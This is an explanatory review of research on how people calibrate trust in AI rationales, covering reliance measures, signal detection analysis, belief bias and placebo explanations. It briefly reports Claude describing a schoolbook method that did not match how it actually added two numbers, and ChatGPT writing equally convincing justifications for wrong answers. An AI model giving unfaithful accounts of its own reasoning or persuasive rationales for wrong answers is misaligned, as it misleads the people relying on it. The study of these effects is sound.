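# Trust calibration when people read AI explanations: rationale quality, prior views and explanation style

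## What it means to trust an AI explanation to the right degree

Trust calibration is the match between how much people trust a machine and how well the machine performs. Engineers and psychologists first studied it with autopilots and factory controllers. Researchers have since applied the idea to AI systems that give reasons for their answers. The practical issue is whether those reasons help readers accept sound answers and reject faulty ones.

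Suppose someone asks an AI system whether it is true that Paris has hosted the Summer Olympics more times than Tokyo. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave this question to people working with ChatGPT. The system answers "false" and explains that Paris hosted the Games in 1900 and 1924, and Tokyo in 1964 and 2021 (a year late because of the pandemic), so the two cities are tied at two each. The person now has to decide whether to believe this. The answer is wrong because Paris hosted again in 2024, but the dates in the reply are all accurate and nothing in the wording shows that one is missing.

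The three sentences are a *rationale*, meaning the reasons an AI gives for its answer. *Trust* is the person's attitude towards the system. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), define it as the attitude that an agent will help people reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and they have something to lose. *Reliance* is what the person does. Someone who comes away believing that the claim about Paris is false has relied on the AI, and since the AI was wrong, this is *overreliance*. *Underreliance* is the opposite error, rejecting an answer that is right. Had the AI answered "true" and mentioned 2024, a person who stuck to a hunch that Tokyo was ahead would have made it. (Accepting the AI's answer can mean rejecting the claim, as it does here, and in discussions of fact-checking it is easy to mix up the two.)

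*Appropriate reliance*, in a common definition cited by *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023), means agreeing with the AI when it is correct and disagreeing when it is not. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experimental papers, favours a slightly more demanding version, in which the person must be able to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. This matters because a reader who accepts every answer from an AI that is right nineteen times in twenty will make few mistakes without telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

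Trust in a system is also different from reliance on it. Lee and See describe trust using a sequence from social psychology, in which beliefs about a machine shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic controller but leave it off because engaging it takes too long. Raees and Papangelis note that people may also have to rely on a system they do not much trust. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' self-reported reliance on an AI correlated only moderately with how often they followed its advice (r = 0.425). A high score on a trust questionnaire therefore cannot show that people relied on the right answers.

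Exchanges like the Olympic one are now routine on the social network X, where users reply to a post by asking the platform's AI assistant, Grok, whether the post is true, and typically get an answer within seconds. For *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) collected 47,899 such requests from January and February 2026. Where Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged 51.4% of the posts true. Only 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% referred to unnamed reports or searches, which gave readers very little to follow up, and the rest offered no evidence.

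### Rationales and faithful explanations

A rationale gives reasons to believe an answer is right, but it need not describe how the system reached that answer. An explanation that does so accurately is *faithful*. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insist on separating faithfulness from *plausibility*, which is how convincing people find an explanation.

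For example, Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examines the computation inside the company's model Claude as it added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the sum, another worked out the last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When asked how it had reached 95, Claude described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1, which correctly justifies the answer but is a false description of how Claude computed it.

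Conversely, an explanation may describe a model's process well but give the reader no reason to believe its prediction. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME, a method that explains a single prediction by fitting a simple model to the complicated one's behaviour on similar inputs. They applied it to a classifier that distinguished texts about Christianity from texts about atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have no connection with either subject.

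A reader usually cannot tell whether an explanation matches how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who understood the model well enough to judge this would not need the explanation. When researchers ask readers to rate explanations, the readers are rating plausibility. They have the same difficulty with a *reasoning trace*, the intermediate text that many models produce before the answer, even though it reads like thinking. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, found that readers barely beat chance at picking out which earlier step had influenced a later one. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, found that language models reading the same kind of text could only partly identify the steps that mattered.

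How much an explanation's faithfulness matters depends on what the reader wants to know. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who takes an explanation to show how a model predicted that a defendant would reoffend. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case for that judge. Someone who only wants an answer to a question about the Olympics can ignore how the model works and ask whether the reasons hold up.

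Jacovi and Goldberg also imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. These explanations are worthless as descriptions of the model, but users would still do better with them because the nicer-looking ones accompany the right answers. To rely appropriately on individual answers, users need some visible difference between the right and wrong ones, which a faithful explanation may or may not provide.

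### From automation to explanation

Concern about misplaced trust predates language models. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished several ways people go wrong with automation. *Misuse* is overreliance, which can lead operators to monitor a machine poorly or make biased decisions. *Disuse* is neglecting automation that could have helped, often because of frequent false alarms. *Abuse* is automating a job without considering the people who must work with the machine. Lee and See give examples of misuse and disuse. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when its automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers, which put the benefits of the automation at risk.

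Lee and See proposed matching trust to the machine's capability. Trust that exceeds this capability is overtrust, and trust that falls short of it is distrust. Their advice to designers begins "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust." They also wanted trust to have good *resolution*, meaning that it should rise and fall with the machine's capability. Someone whose trust never changes can be right about the machine on average and still trust it at the wrong times. Among other things, they suggested showing operators the machine's process, including intermediate results, in an understandable form.

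Researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to make the outputs of machine learning intelligible, took up much the same hope. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, ran a programme called *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that aimed to let users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate how this might work with a doctor using a model that predicts flu. Their method, LIME, lists sneezing and headache as symptoms that counted towards the prediction and the lack of fatigue as one that counted against it. The doctor can then use their own knowledge of flu to accept or reject the prediction. Yet the evidence that Ribeiro and colleagues offer for explanations includes a finding that they make people more willing to accept film recommendations. Much of the later dispute is about whether explanations help people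 judge which outputs to accept or just lead them to accept more.

Lee and See asked designers to display a machine's actual intermediate results. A chatbot's rationale is instead more text from the model that produced the answer, and it can repeat the answer's mistake, as the Olympic reply does. Kim and colleagues note that some authors expect such explanations to help users spot incorrect answers, while earlier experiments suggest that in many settings the mere presence of an explanation makes people rely on the AI more, whether or not they should.

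### Three biases

Psychologists explain readers' mistakes in several ways. In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, Romeo and Conti (2025) describe *automation bias* as a tendency to favour an automated recommendation over one's own judgement, even when more accurate, contradictory information is available. It leads to errors of commission, such as repeating the wrong Olympic answer without looking up a list of host cities, and to errors of omission, where people fail to act because the system raised no alert. *Confirmation bias* is the tendency to look for, interpret and remember information in ways that support one's existing beliefs.

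*Belief bias* concerns arguments. People judge whether a conclusion follows partly by whether they believe it. González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021), in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, repeat a pair of syllogisms that shows the effect:

- All birds are animals; no animals can fly; therefore no birds can fly.
- All cats are animals; no animals can fly; therefore no cats can fly.

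Both arguments are valid and use the same false premise about animals, but people call the one about birds invalid more often. The obvious difference is that everyone knows birds can fly. A rationale is also an argument, and readers may judge it by their *prior view*, which is what they believed about the question before the AI answered. They may accept weak reasons for *congruent advice*, which is advice that agrees with that view, and find fault with good reasons against their view.

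Still, a prior view is often knowledge. The person who remembers the 2024 Games rightly rejects the Olympic answer because of what they already believed, and the doctor in the flu example is supposed to do the same kind of checking. Knowledge and prejudice can look the same to an observer, since both make people accept advice that fits what they think. Telling them apart requires comparing cases where the prior view is right with cases where it is wrong.

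### What counts as a right answer

We have assumed so far that the AI's answer is right or wrong and that somebody can find out which. This assumption fits some questions better than others.

Readers can check the answers to some tasks on the spot, such as sums and factual questions for which a trusted source exists. Fok and Weld give the example of a maze. If an AI says only that the maze has a way through, the person must either take this on faith or solve the maze. If the AI also draws the path, the person can quickly trace it with a finger. Fok and Weld compare this to NP-complete problems in computer science, where finding a solution probably takes exponential time but checking a proposed one is fast. However, a drawn path that runs through a wall does not show that the answer is wrong, because the maze may have another way out. Apart from that complication, "appropriate" trust has its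 plainest meaning in these tasks, which is to accept the answer if it is right and reject it if it is wrong.

Expert judgements are harder to verify. An expert learns only later, if ever, whether a defendant will reoffend or which treatment suits a patient with sepsis. If the judge keeps the defendant in jail, the prediction about reoffending can't be tested. A list of the factors that weighed most in a prediction gives the expert something to consider, but Fok and Weld think it rarely lets anyone verify the prediction. Sensible decisions can also turn out badly. A doctor who follows a system with a much better record than her own has arguably done the right thing even when the system is wrong. Fok and Weld therefore separate *outcome-graded* reliance, which depends on whether the advice was correct, from *strategy-graded* reliance, which depends on whether following it was a good policy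 given what the person could know.

Questions of opinion, such as whether a city should ban cars from its centre, have no agreed answer, so readers cannot overrely on an AI in the strict sense. They can still judge the reasons it gives well or badly. The facts in a rationale may be false, or the conclusion may not follow from them, and a careful reader would hold rationales for and against the ban to the same standard.

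It is not always obvious whether a reader could check the answer to a question. Nine in ten of the answered Grok requests were about whether a stated claim was true, but Wack and Warren also cite an earlier study in which professional fact-checkers rated 188 posts and agreed with one another only 59.3% of the time, hardly more than Grok agreed with them (57.9%). Scoring readers against one fact-checker's verdicts on posts like these will count some reasonable disagreement as error.

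Researchers hold three views of what AI explanations do. One is that they mainly persuade, making people more willing to accept whatever the AI answers. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), for instance, found that the effect of explanations on whether people followed advice did not measurably differ between right and wrong advice. Fok and Weld hold instead that explanations help to the extent that they let a reader verify the answer, so the benefit would depend on the task and on what the reader can check. The third view emphasizes the reader's own beliefs. Romeo and Conti warn that users may over-rely on models that reinforce their biases and under-rely on models that could correct them. A single result often fits more than one of these views, but they differ on questions that experiments can address. Do reasons raise acceptance of wrong answers as much as of right ones? Can readers tell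 a sound rationale from a faulty one when they cannot check the answer itself? Does a person's prior view predict acceptance better than the quality of the reasons does? Does agreement on a contested opinion lead people to trust the AI on other matters? Does changing the length or wording of an explanation change acceptance when the reasons stay the same?

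## How researchers measure whether acceptance is warranted

Experiments on these questions need cases with known answers, an AI that is sometimes wrong, and a record of what people decide. In the most common design, participants judge a case alone, see the AI's answer, and then judge the case again. Psychologists who study advice-taking call this a judge-advisor system. Other experiments show the AI's answer from the start and record a single judgement. Of the 22 papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 collected a judgement before showing the AI's answer and four used the single-judgement design (a few ran both).

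Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, asked 200 people whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Participants gave a verdict, saw the AI's verdict, and could then change their own. Half also saw highlighting on the words that had counted most in the AI's decision. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, showed people an AI's answers to hard science and maths problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam and asked whether each answer was right. Only participants who said they already knew the solution wrote it down first.

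Researchers can measure what the AI changed by asking people for a judgement before they see its output. Without that first judgement, researchers can't tell whether the AI misled someone who answered wrongly or whether that person would have got it wrong anyway.

Experimenters also decide how often the AI is wrong, usually by choosing the cases. Schemmer and colleagues had a classifier with 86% accuracy, but they picked eight reviews that it got right and eight that it got wrong, so the advice participants saw was right only half the time. Palod and colleagues likewise gave each person four right and four wrong answers from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, asked people to predict which university students would drop out. Simple models could do this with over 95% accuracy on their data, so they scripted 15 predictions instead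 of using a real model, and made four of them wrong, for an accuracy of 73%.

To measure how people handle an AI's errors, a study has to show them enough errors. If the AI is right 95% of the time, someone who judges 16 cases will see less than one error on average. Palod and colleagues add that a nearly perfect AI makes every kind of explanation look good, even if readers accept everything. Spillner and colleagues wanted an AI about as good as their participants (people in a pilot study scored 70%), so that neither following it blindly nor ignoring it would be the obvious choice.

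### Agreement, switching and what they leave out

The simplest measure is the *agreement rate*, the share of all cases in which the final judgement matches the AI's answer. The *switch rate* covers only the cases where the person's first judgement differed from the AI's answer, and is the share of those in which the person went over to the AI's side. For numerical estimates, researchers use *weight on advice*:

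weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

Someone who values a house at 200,000, hears 300,000 from the AI and settles on 250,000 has given the advice a weight of 0.5.

None of these measures accounts for whether the AI was right. The agreement rate also doesn't separate persuasion from coincidence, since people who never change their minds will still agree with an AI whose answers tend to match their own.

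The traditional remedy is to count overreliance and underreliance separately, as the share of wrong AI answers that people accept and the share of right ones that they reject. Schemmer and colleagues object that coincidence still gets in. If a participant and the AI both take a fake review for a genuine one, the participant's mistake counts as overreliance even though the AI changed nothing. They therefore drop every case in which the first judgement and the AI's answer agree. On a yes-or-no question, exactly one of the two is right in the cases that remain, which gives two rates:

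relative AI reliance = times the person switched to right advice / times the person was wrong at first and the AI was right

relative self-reliance = times the person resisted wrong advice / times the person was right at first and the AI was wrong

A perfect score is 1 on both. About half the papers in Raees and Papangelis's review use these rates.

Relative self-reliance and relative AI reliance have to be read together. In the group that saw no highlighting, relative self-reliance was 72%, which Schemmer and colleagues took to mean that people could largely tell when the AI was wrong. But relative AI reliance was only 29.6%, meaning that participants switched to right advice only slightly more often than to wrong advice (28.1%). They were reluctant to switch whether or not the advice was right.

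With highlighting, people switched to right advice 38.9% of the time and to wrong advice 30.6% of the time. Only the increase in switching to right advice was significant, and just barely (p = 0.05, against p = 0.54 for wrong advice). Schemmer and colleagues conclude that highlighting did more than raise acceptance in general, but this seems too strong. The gap between the two switching rates grew by about 7 percentage points, and the reported test statistics imply a standard error of roughly 6 points for that change (if the two rates are independent). They also found that people who reported more trust in the AI switched more often to both right and wrong advice, which is what a general willingness to accept would produce.

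In a much larger body of data, people were somewhat more likely to accept AI advice when it was right, but they showed the same reluctance to accept it. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled over 41,000 judgements from ten datasets, covering medical images, fake news, online reviews and predictions of rearrest. The AI was right 77% of the time. When it contradicted people, they switched to its answer in 34% of the cases where it was right and 20% of the cases where it was wrong. Because the AI was also right more often than wrong when it contradicted them, people erred far more often by rejecting good advice (about 14% of all cases) than by accepting bad advice (under 3%).

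These figures describe people who had already committed to a different answer. Palod and colleagues' participants had not committed to an answer and mostly could not solve the problems. They accepted between 57% and 66% of answers from an AI that was wrong half the time. This difference may partly explain why some papers conclude that people follow AI too much and others that they follow it too little.

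### Discrimination and the acceptance threshold

Where there is no first judgement, researchers can score readers the way doctors score a diagnostic test. Palod and colleagues use:

- *precision*, the share of accepted answers that are right
- *recall*, the share of right answers that the reader accepts
- *false trust*, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, which is 1 minus precision

A reader can get perfect recall by accepting everything, and can usually lower false trust by accepting only the most convincing answers. So neither measure alone shows whether an explanation made someone better at judging answers.

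Signal detection theory, a method from the psychology of perception, separates the two things that are mixed up here. It assumes that each AI answer strikes the reader as more or less convincing, and that the reader accepts any answer that is convincing enough. Let H be the share of right answers that the reader accepts and F the share of wrong ones. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas:

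discrimination: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

acceptance threshold: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A d′ of 0 means the reader accepts right and wrong answers equally often. A negative c means the reader accepts answers readily, and a positive c means the reader is hard to convince. An explanation that only persuades will lower c and leave d′ unchanged, whereas one that helps people tell right answers from wrong ones will raise d′.

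In a short experiment, someone who sees four wrong answers may well accept all or none of them, which makes z infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) recommends the usual fix, which is to add 0.5 to the number of answers accepted and 1 to the total.

A hypothetical reader accepts 75% of right answers and 55% of wrong ones, which gives a d′ of 0.55 and a c of −0.40. This reader judges 200 answers from an AI that is right half the time, then 200 from one that is right 90% of the time.

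| | AI right 50% of the time | AI right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted / rejected | 75 / 25 | 135 / 45 |
| Wrong answers accepted / rejected | 55 / 45 | 11 / 9 |
| False trust | 42% | 7.5% |
| Reader's judgements that are correct | 60% | 72% |
| Score from accepting everything | 50% | 90% |

The reader behaves the same way in both columns. False trust falls from 42% to 7.5% only because the second AI makes fewer mistakes. The reader's score rises from 60% to 72%, but the reader's judgement helps only with the weaker AI, where judging each answer scores 10 points more than accepting everything. With the stronger AI, it scores 18 points less, because the reader rejects 45 right answers to catch 9 wrong ones. For this reader, the two strategies score the same when the AI is right about 64% of the time.

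Whether those 45 rejections are a bad bargain also depends on the stakes. If acting on a wrong answer does more than five times as much harm as rejecting a right one, this reader is better off judging than accepting everything, even with the stronger AI. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* accordingly treats overreliance as a threshold that is too lenient for the stakes. In signal detection theory, the best policy is to accept an answer when an impression that convincing is at least β times as likely to come from a right answer as from a wrong one, where

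β = (share of answers that are wrong / share that are right) × (cost of accepting a wrong answer / cost of rejecting a right one)

If the two kinds of error are equally bad, β is 1 for the weaker AI and 1/9 for the stronger. Our reader is so bad at telling correct answers from incorrect ones that a β of 1/9 means accepting almost everything.

### What the choice of measure does to a result

Palod and colleagues' data show how much the choice of measure can matter. People who saw the AI's reasoning trace judged 60.4% of answers correctly, as did people who saw a two-sided explanation, which gave arguments for and against the answer. Trace readers accepted 75% of right answers and 54% of wrong ones, while readers of two-sided explanations accepted 67.7% and 46.9%. Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided explanation improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

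Applying the formulas to the same percentages gives a different result. Discrimination is 0.57 for traces and 0.54 for two-sided explanations, against 0.16 for people who saw the answer alone. The first two groups differ in their threshold, which is −0.39 for traces and −0.19 for two-sided explanations. On this measure, traces helped people discriminate about as much as two-sided explanations did, but also made them more willing to accept answers. However, each group had only 25 people, who saw four answers of each kind, so each d′ has a standard error of nearly 0.2. That is too imprecise to rank the two formats, and it leaves some doubt about whether either beats showing no explanation.

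A study can report a gain in appropriate reliance, meaning the overall share of cases that people handle correctly, even if people get no better at overriding wrong advice. A general rise in acceptance will produce such a gain whenever the AI is right more often than wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, adding explanations raised this share by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance.

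Most of the experiments resemble the left-hand column of the table more than the right. Current models answer many kinds of question correctly far more often than 50 or 75% of the time, so a false-trust figure of 40-odd percent from a study whose AI was wrong half the time is not a good estimate of how often chatbot users are misled. Comparisons between explanation styles apply better to everyday chatbot use if they are based on H and F, which do not depend on the mix of right and wrong answers.

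Even H and F apply to a new setting only if the readers and errors stay the same. People who see a mistake in every second answer may become warier than people who rarely see one. A strong model's mistakes may also be harder to spot than a weak model's, and an experimenter who samples errors from an older system will miss this. If the AI is right 90% of the time, people's responses to its wrong answers can change the total score by at most 10 points, so looking only at that score would hide unwarranted acceptance. Reporting acceptance of right and wrong answers separately, along with how often the AI was right, is therefore more informative.

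### Confidence ratings

A yes-or-no judgement doesn't show how sure the reader was, so some researchers ask readers for the probability that the AI's answer is right. They can use these probabilities to compute a *Brier score*, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the answer was right, 0 if it was wrong). A lower score is better. Researchers can also compute a *calibration gap*, which in its simplest form is the reader's average stated probability minus the share of answers that were right.

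Suppose the AI gets six answers out of ten right. A reader who gives every answer an 80% chance of being right has a Brier score of 0.28 and a calibration gap of 20 points. A reader who gives every answer a 60% chance scores 0.24 and has no gap, but still cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. To get a perfect score of 0, a reader would have to be certain that the six right answers were right and the other four wrong.

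*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) measures calibration and discrimination separately. Its "calibration gap" is how much worse people's confidence tracks accuracy than the model's own confidence does. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) similarly compares people's trust ratings with the accuracy of the predictions they saw.

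### Comparing people with an ideal decision-maker

All the measures so far treat accepting a wrong answer as an error. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) criticize this definition because it does not distinguish someone who followed the AI when it was about as likely to be right as they were from someone who followed it when it was much less likely to be right. The definition can also produce contradictory diagnoses. When people working with an AI do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, they seem to be relying on it too little. Yet researchers who apply the usual definition to such results often find that most of the loss comes from accepting wrong answers, which they call overreliance.

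Guo and colleagues define reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI when the two disagree. They then compare four scores:

- The *baseline* comes from always following the AI or always following one's own first judgement, whichever is better.
- The *benchmark* is what an ideal decision-maker would get by choosing between the two answers case by case, knowing how likely each is to be right given everything on the screen.
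- The *constrained benchmark* is what the same ideal decision-maker would get if forced to follow the AI exactly as often as the real participants did.
- The last score is the one that participants actually got.

The distance from the baseline to the benchmark is the most that good judgement could add, and Guo and colleagues express the losses as fractions of it:

reliance loss = (benchmark − constrained benchmark) / (benchmark − baseline)

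discrimination loss = (constrained benchmark − actual score) / (benchmark − baseline)

Suppose the baseline is 70%, the benchmark 90%, the constrained benchmark 88% and the actual score 72%. The reliance loss is then 10% and the discrimination loss 80%. These people follow the AI about as often as they should, but on the wrong cases, so telling them to trust it more or less would do little good.

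Guo and colleagues re-analysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues (2021) in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations failed to improve scores because they made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues found that participants did follow the AI more often than an ideal decision-maker would have, but that this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss was discrimination loss, which comes from failing to distinguish when to follow the AI from when to follow one's own judgment, and explanations did not measurably reduce it. In an earlier hotel-review experiment by Lai and Tan (2019), the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little by considering the human's view. Experiments like this leave little room for people to improve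 on the AI's performance.

The benchmark is harder to estimate than the other measures. Every review or exam question is different, so there are no repeated cases to show how often each side tends to be right. In their main analysis, Guo and colleagues in effect let the ideal decision-maker know which answer was right in each case, a standard no real person could reach. They report that their conclusions held when they grouped similar cases to get a more cautious estimate.

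They also assume that explanations don't help the ideal decision-maker, who has already extracted all the information in the case and the AI's answer. This assumption is reasonable when the explanation highlights words in a review, but less so when a chatbot's rationale adds facts that the reader did not have.

### Stated trust, and the effect of asking first

Questionnaires take less effort than behavioural measures, and 20 of the 22 papers in Raees and Papangelis's review used some kind of self-report alongside behavioural measures. Spillner and colleagues' experiment is a good test of how closely the two agree. They recruited 300 people, of whom 298 finished, and gave them records of students' grades, family background and tuition debt. Each participant predicted whether 15 students would graduate or drop out, with help from a scripted AI. Half the participants made a prediction before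 seeing the AI's, and the rest saw the AI's straight away. Within each half, some people also saw the three facts that best supported the AI's prediction. Afterwards, everyone filled in a trust questionnaire.

Stated trust correlated only weakly with behaviour. Its correlation was 0.25 with both the agreement rate and the switch rate, so it accounts for about 6% of the differences between people in either one. Even the higher correlation in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (0.425) leaves more than 80% of the variation unexplained. The agreement and switch rates correlated much more strongly with each other (0.70). People who considered themselves knowledgeable about the subject reported more trust in the AI but did not rely on it more.

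Spillner and colleagues found that people who made their own prediction before seeing the AI's were more likely to accept its wrong predictions, with odds about 1.6 times as high (p = 0.001). This is surprising because many researchers have regarded asking first as a safeguard, reasoning that people who have committed to an answer might look at the AI's more critically. In their abstract, Spillner and colleagues report only "no evidence" that asking first reduces overreliance, but the increase is clear in their results, and they state it plainly elsewhere in the paper. Overall agreement with the AI rose slightly, but not quite significantly (p = 0.06).

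Earlier evidence suggests the opposite. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that asking people for their own answer first reduced overreliance compared with showing the AI's answer and an explanation immediately. In another study, veterinary radiologists who had to commit first were less likely to agree with the AI. Spillner and colleagues' result is based on four wrong predictions, the same for every participant, in an imaginary job where nothing depended on being right. The studies suggest that asking first can change how people respond to the AI, and that the direction may vary with the task, but they don't show that it generally makes people more gullible.

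The switch rate and Schemmer and colleagues' two rates all require a first judgement. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that people may become anchored to that judgement, which could explain why their participants so seldom switched, and they call their measure an approximation of real behaviour. As an alternative, they propose using data from people who worked without AI to estimate what a participant would have answered alone.

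The effect of explanations on trust also depended on whether people made their own prediction first. Among those who did, people who saw explanations reported more trust than people who did not (3.34 against 3.20 on a five-point scale). Among those who saw the AI's prediction straight away, people who saw explanations reported less trust (3.09 against 3.25). Two studies of the same explanations could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether explanations build trust if only one asked people to predict first.

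### When readers' own beliefs pick the winner

Asking readers for a judgement before they see an explanation is one way to find out what they would have thought without it. González and colleagues showed in 2021 what can go wrong when researchers ignore readers' prior views. They studied models that answer a question by picking out words from a passage. Participants predicted which words the model would pick, whether or not those words were the right answer. Some saw only the question and the passage. Others also saw the ten words that had most influenced the model, according to one of two methods, gradients or integrated gradients.

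The usual test at the time used a good model and ordinary passages. In that test, people who saw highlighting from integrated gradients predicted the model's answer 84% of the time, compared with 79% with plain gradients. But a good model usually gives the right answer, so participants could do well by answering the question themselves.

González and colleagues therefore added conditions in which this would not work. In one, they trained a model to ignore the meaning of the question and always pick the first place in the passage where the question's last word appeared. People who saw no highlighting did not work out this rule. They named the correct answer 48% of the time and the model's actual choice only 16% of the time. With highlighting, they named the model's choice 69% of the time for plain gradients and 58% for integrated gradients, which reversed the ranking of the two methods. A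 second control added distracting sentences that fool models but not people. Plain gradients kept its lead with the bad model (72% against 63%), but both methods fell to about 50% with the good model.

In another experiment, people looked at highlighting from two models and chose the one they thought would perform better. When one model was good and the other was the last-word model, they chose correctly 95% of the time with integrated gradients and 89% with plain gradients, not a significant difference. When the weaker model was mediocre instead, they still chose correctly 85% of the time with plain gradients, but only 52% of the time, about chance, with integrated gradients. Half of the comments from people who saw integrated gradients in this second comparison were complaints that the highlighted words were irrelevant.

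The participants were crowd workers, and González and colleagues allow that integrated gradients might be the more faithful method and more useful to engineers. Prior beliefs also did not explain all of the results, since people predicted only 45% of even the good model's answers without highlighting. But the usual test alone would have favored the method that did worse once people could no longer rely on their prior beliefs. Studies of acceptance carry the same risk. If readers would have given most of the AI's right answers themselves and doubted most of its wrong ones anyway, they will seem to tell right from wrong well whatever the rationale contains.

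## The view that explanations mainly persuade

On this view, a rationale increases acceptance of wrong answers about as much as right ones, so it lowers readers' threshold for accepting an answer without improving their ability to tell right from wrong. This can happen if the qualities people respond to are as common in defences of wrong answers as in defences of right ones, even when readers aren't gullible and the rationale contains nothing false.

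Language models can easily produce persuasive explanations for wrong answers. For an experiment, Kim and colleagues asked ChatGPT why the correct answer to a question was correct, and then why the incorrect answer was correct. It wrote a fluent paragraph of relevant facts both times. Participants rated how well these paragraphs justified the answer, giving an average of 5.52 out of 7 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones.

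### How reasons could raise acceptance

Readers may take the mere presence of reasons as a sign of competence. People who know a subject can usually say why they believe something, so an AI that gives reasons seems knowledgeable, even to someone who only skims them. One of Kim and colleagues' participants said they could rely on ChatGPT more when it explained more. In the later experiment, 28 people wrote that they went against the AI when it gave no explanation.

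Readers may also mistake fluency for truth. Someone who doesn't know the subject well enough to judge a rationale's content can still judge how smoothly it reads, how detailed it is and whether it sounds like an expert wrote it. Psychologists have found that people favour longer and more detailed explanations. Developers often train chatbots on people's preferences between answers, and Kim and colleagues suggest that this shapes the text the models produce. The qualities that make an explanation easy to follow may therefore also lead people to rely on it too much.

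Explanations may also stop people from checking. Looking something up takes effort, and a satisfying explanation makes it seem unnecessary. Kim and colleagues let participants write down a follow-up question. When the AI gave a right answer with no explanation or sources, participants wrote one 71.4% of the time, and an explanation cut this to 28.2%. For wrong answers the drop was almost as large, from 65.3% to 27.6%.

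These mechanisms can operate together, but they make different predictions. If only the presence of reasons matters, empty reasons should work as well as good ones. If people are saving effort, they should become harder to persuade when more is at stake.

### Empty reasons

Psychologists tested the effect of empty reasons long before anyone applied the idea to AI. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) approached 120 people who were about to use a photocopier at a New York university and asked to go first. Some heard only the request, while others also heard a real reason ("because I'm in a rush") or an empty one ("because I have to make copies"). The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if the experimenter had more.

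| Share who agreed | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| Large favour | 24% | 24% | 42% |

The study is famous for the result in the top row. Langer and colleagues concluded that people often follow a script in which they agree to a favour if given any reason, without attending to what the reason is. In the bottom row, however, the empty reason did not increase agreement. People seem to have paid attention to the reason when agreeing meant a real wait.

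The evidence for the top row is also thin. Each of the small-favour groups had only 15 or 16 people. With no reason, 9 out of 15 agreed, and with an empty reason, 14 out of 15 did, a difference of five people. Folkes reported four follow-up studies in *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984). In the first, with 82 people, compliance depended on the kind of reason the experimenter gave, which is hard to reconcile with people ignoring the content. A blog post, *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), found that the original study had 1,514 citations, some in recent papers that mention it without scepticism.

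Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested how placebo explanations affect trust in software. They gave 30 people with a background in IT a mock-up of an app that recommends meals, and asked them to plan a diet for their mother. Ten people saw no explanations, ten saw real ones, and ten saw placebo explanations such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." Afterwards, two of the ten people without explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine of the ten who saw placebo explanations and all ten who saw real ones.

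The app recommended a salad for lunch, although the instructions said that the mother liked salad least. None of the ten people in the group without explanations chose it, while four of the ten in each of the other groups did. The placebo did give people some reason to follow the recommendation, though. People read that they would "reach the best result" with the recommended meal because the algorithm had calculated it, and the four in the placebo group who chose the salad said they wanted the best result. Because the groups were so small, Eiband and colleagues describe their results without claiming statistical significance. They suggest that researchers compare real explanations with placebos as well as with no explanation, as drug trials do.

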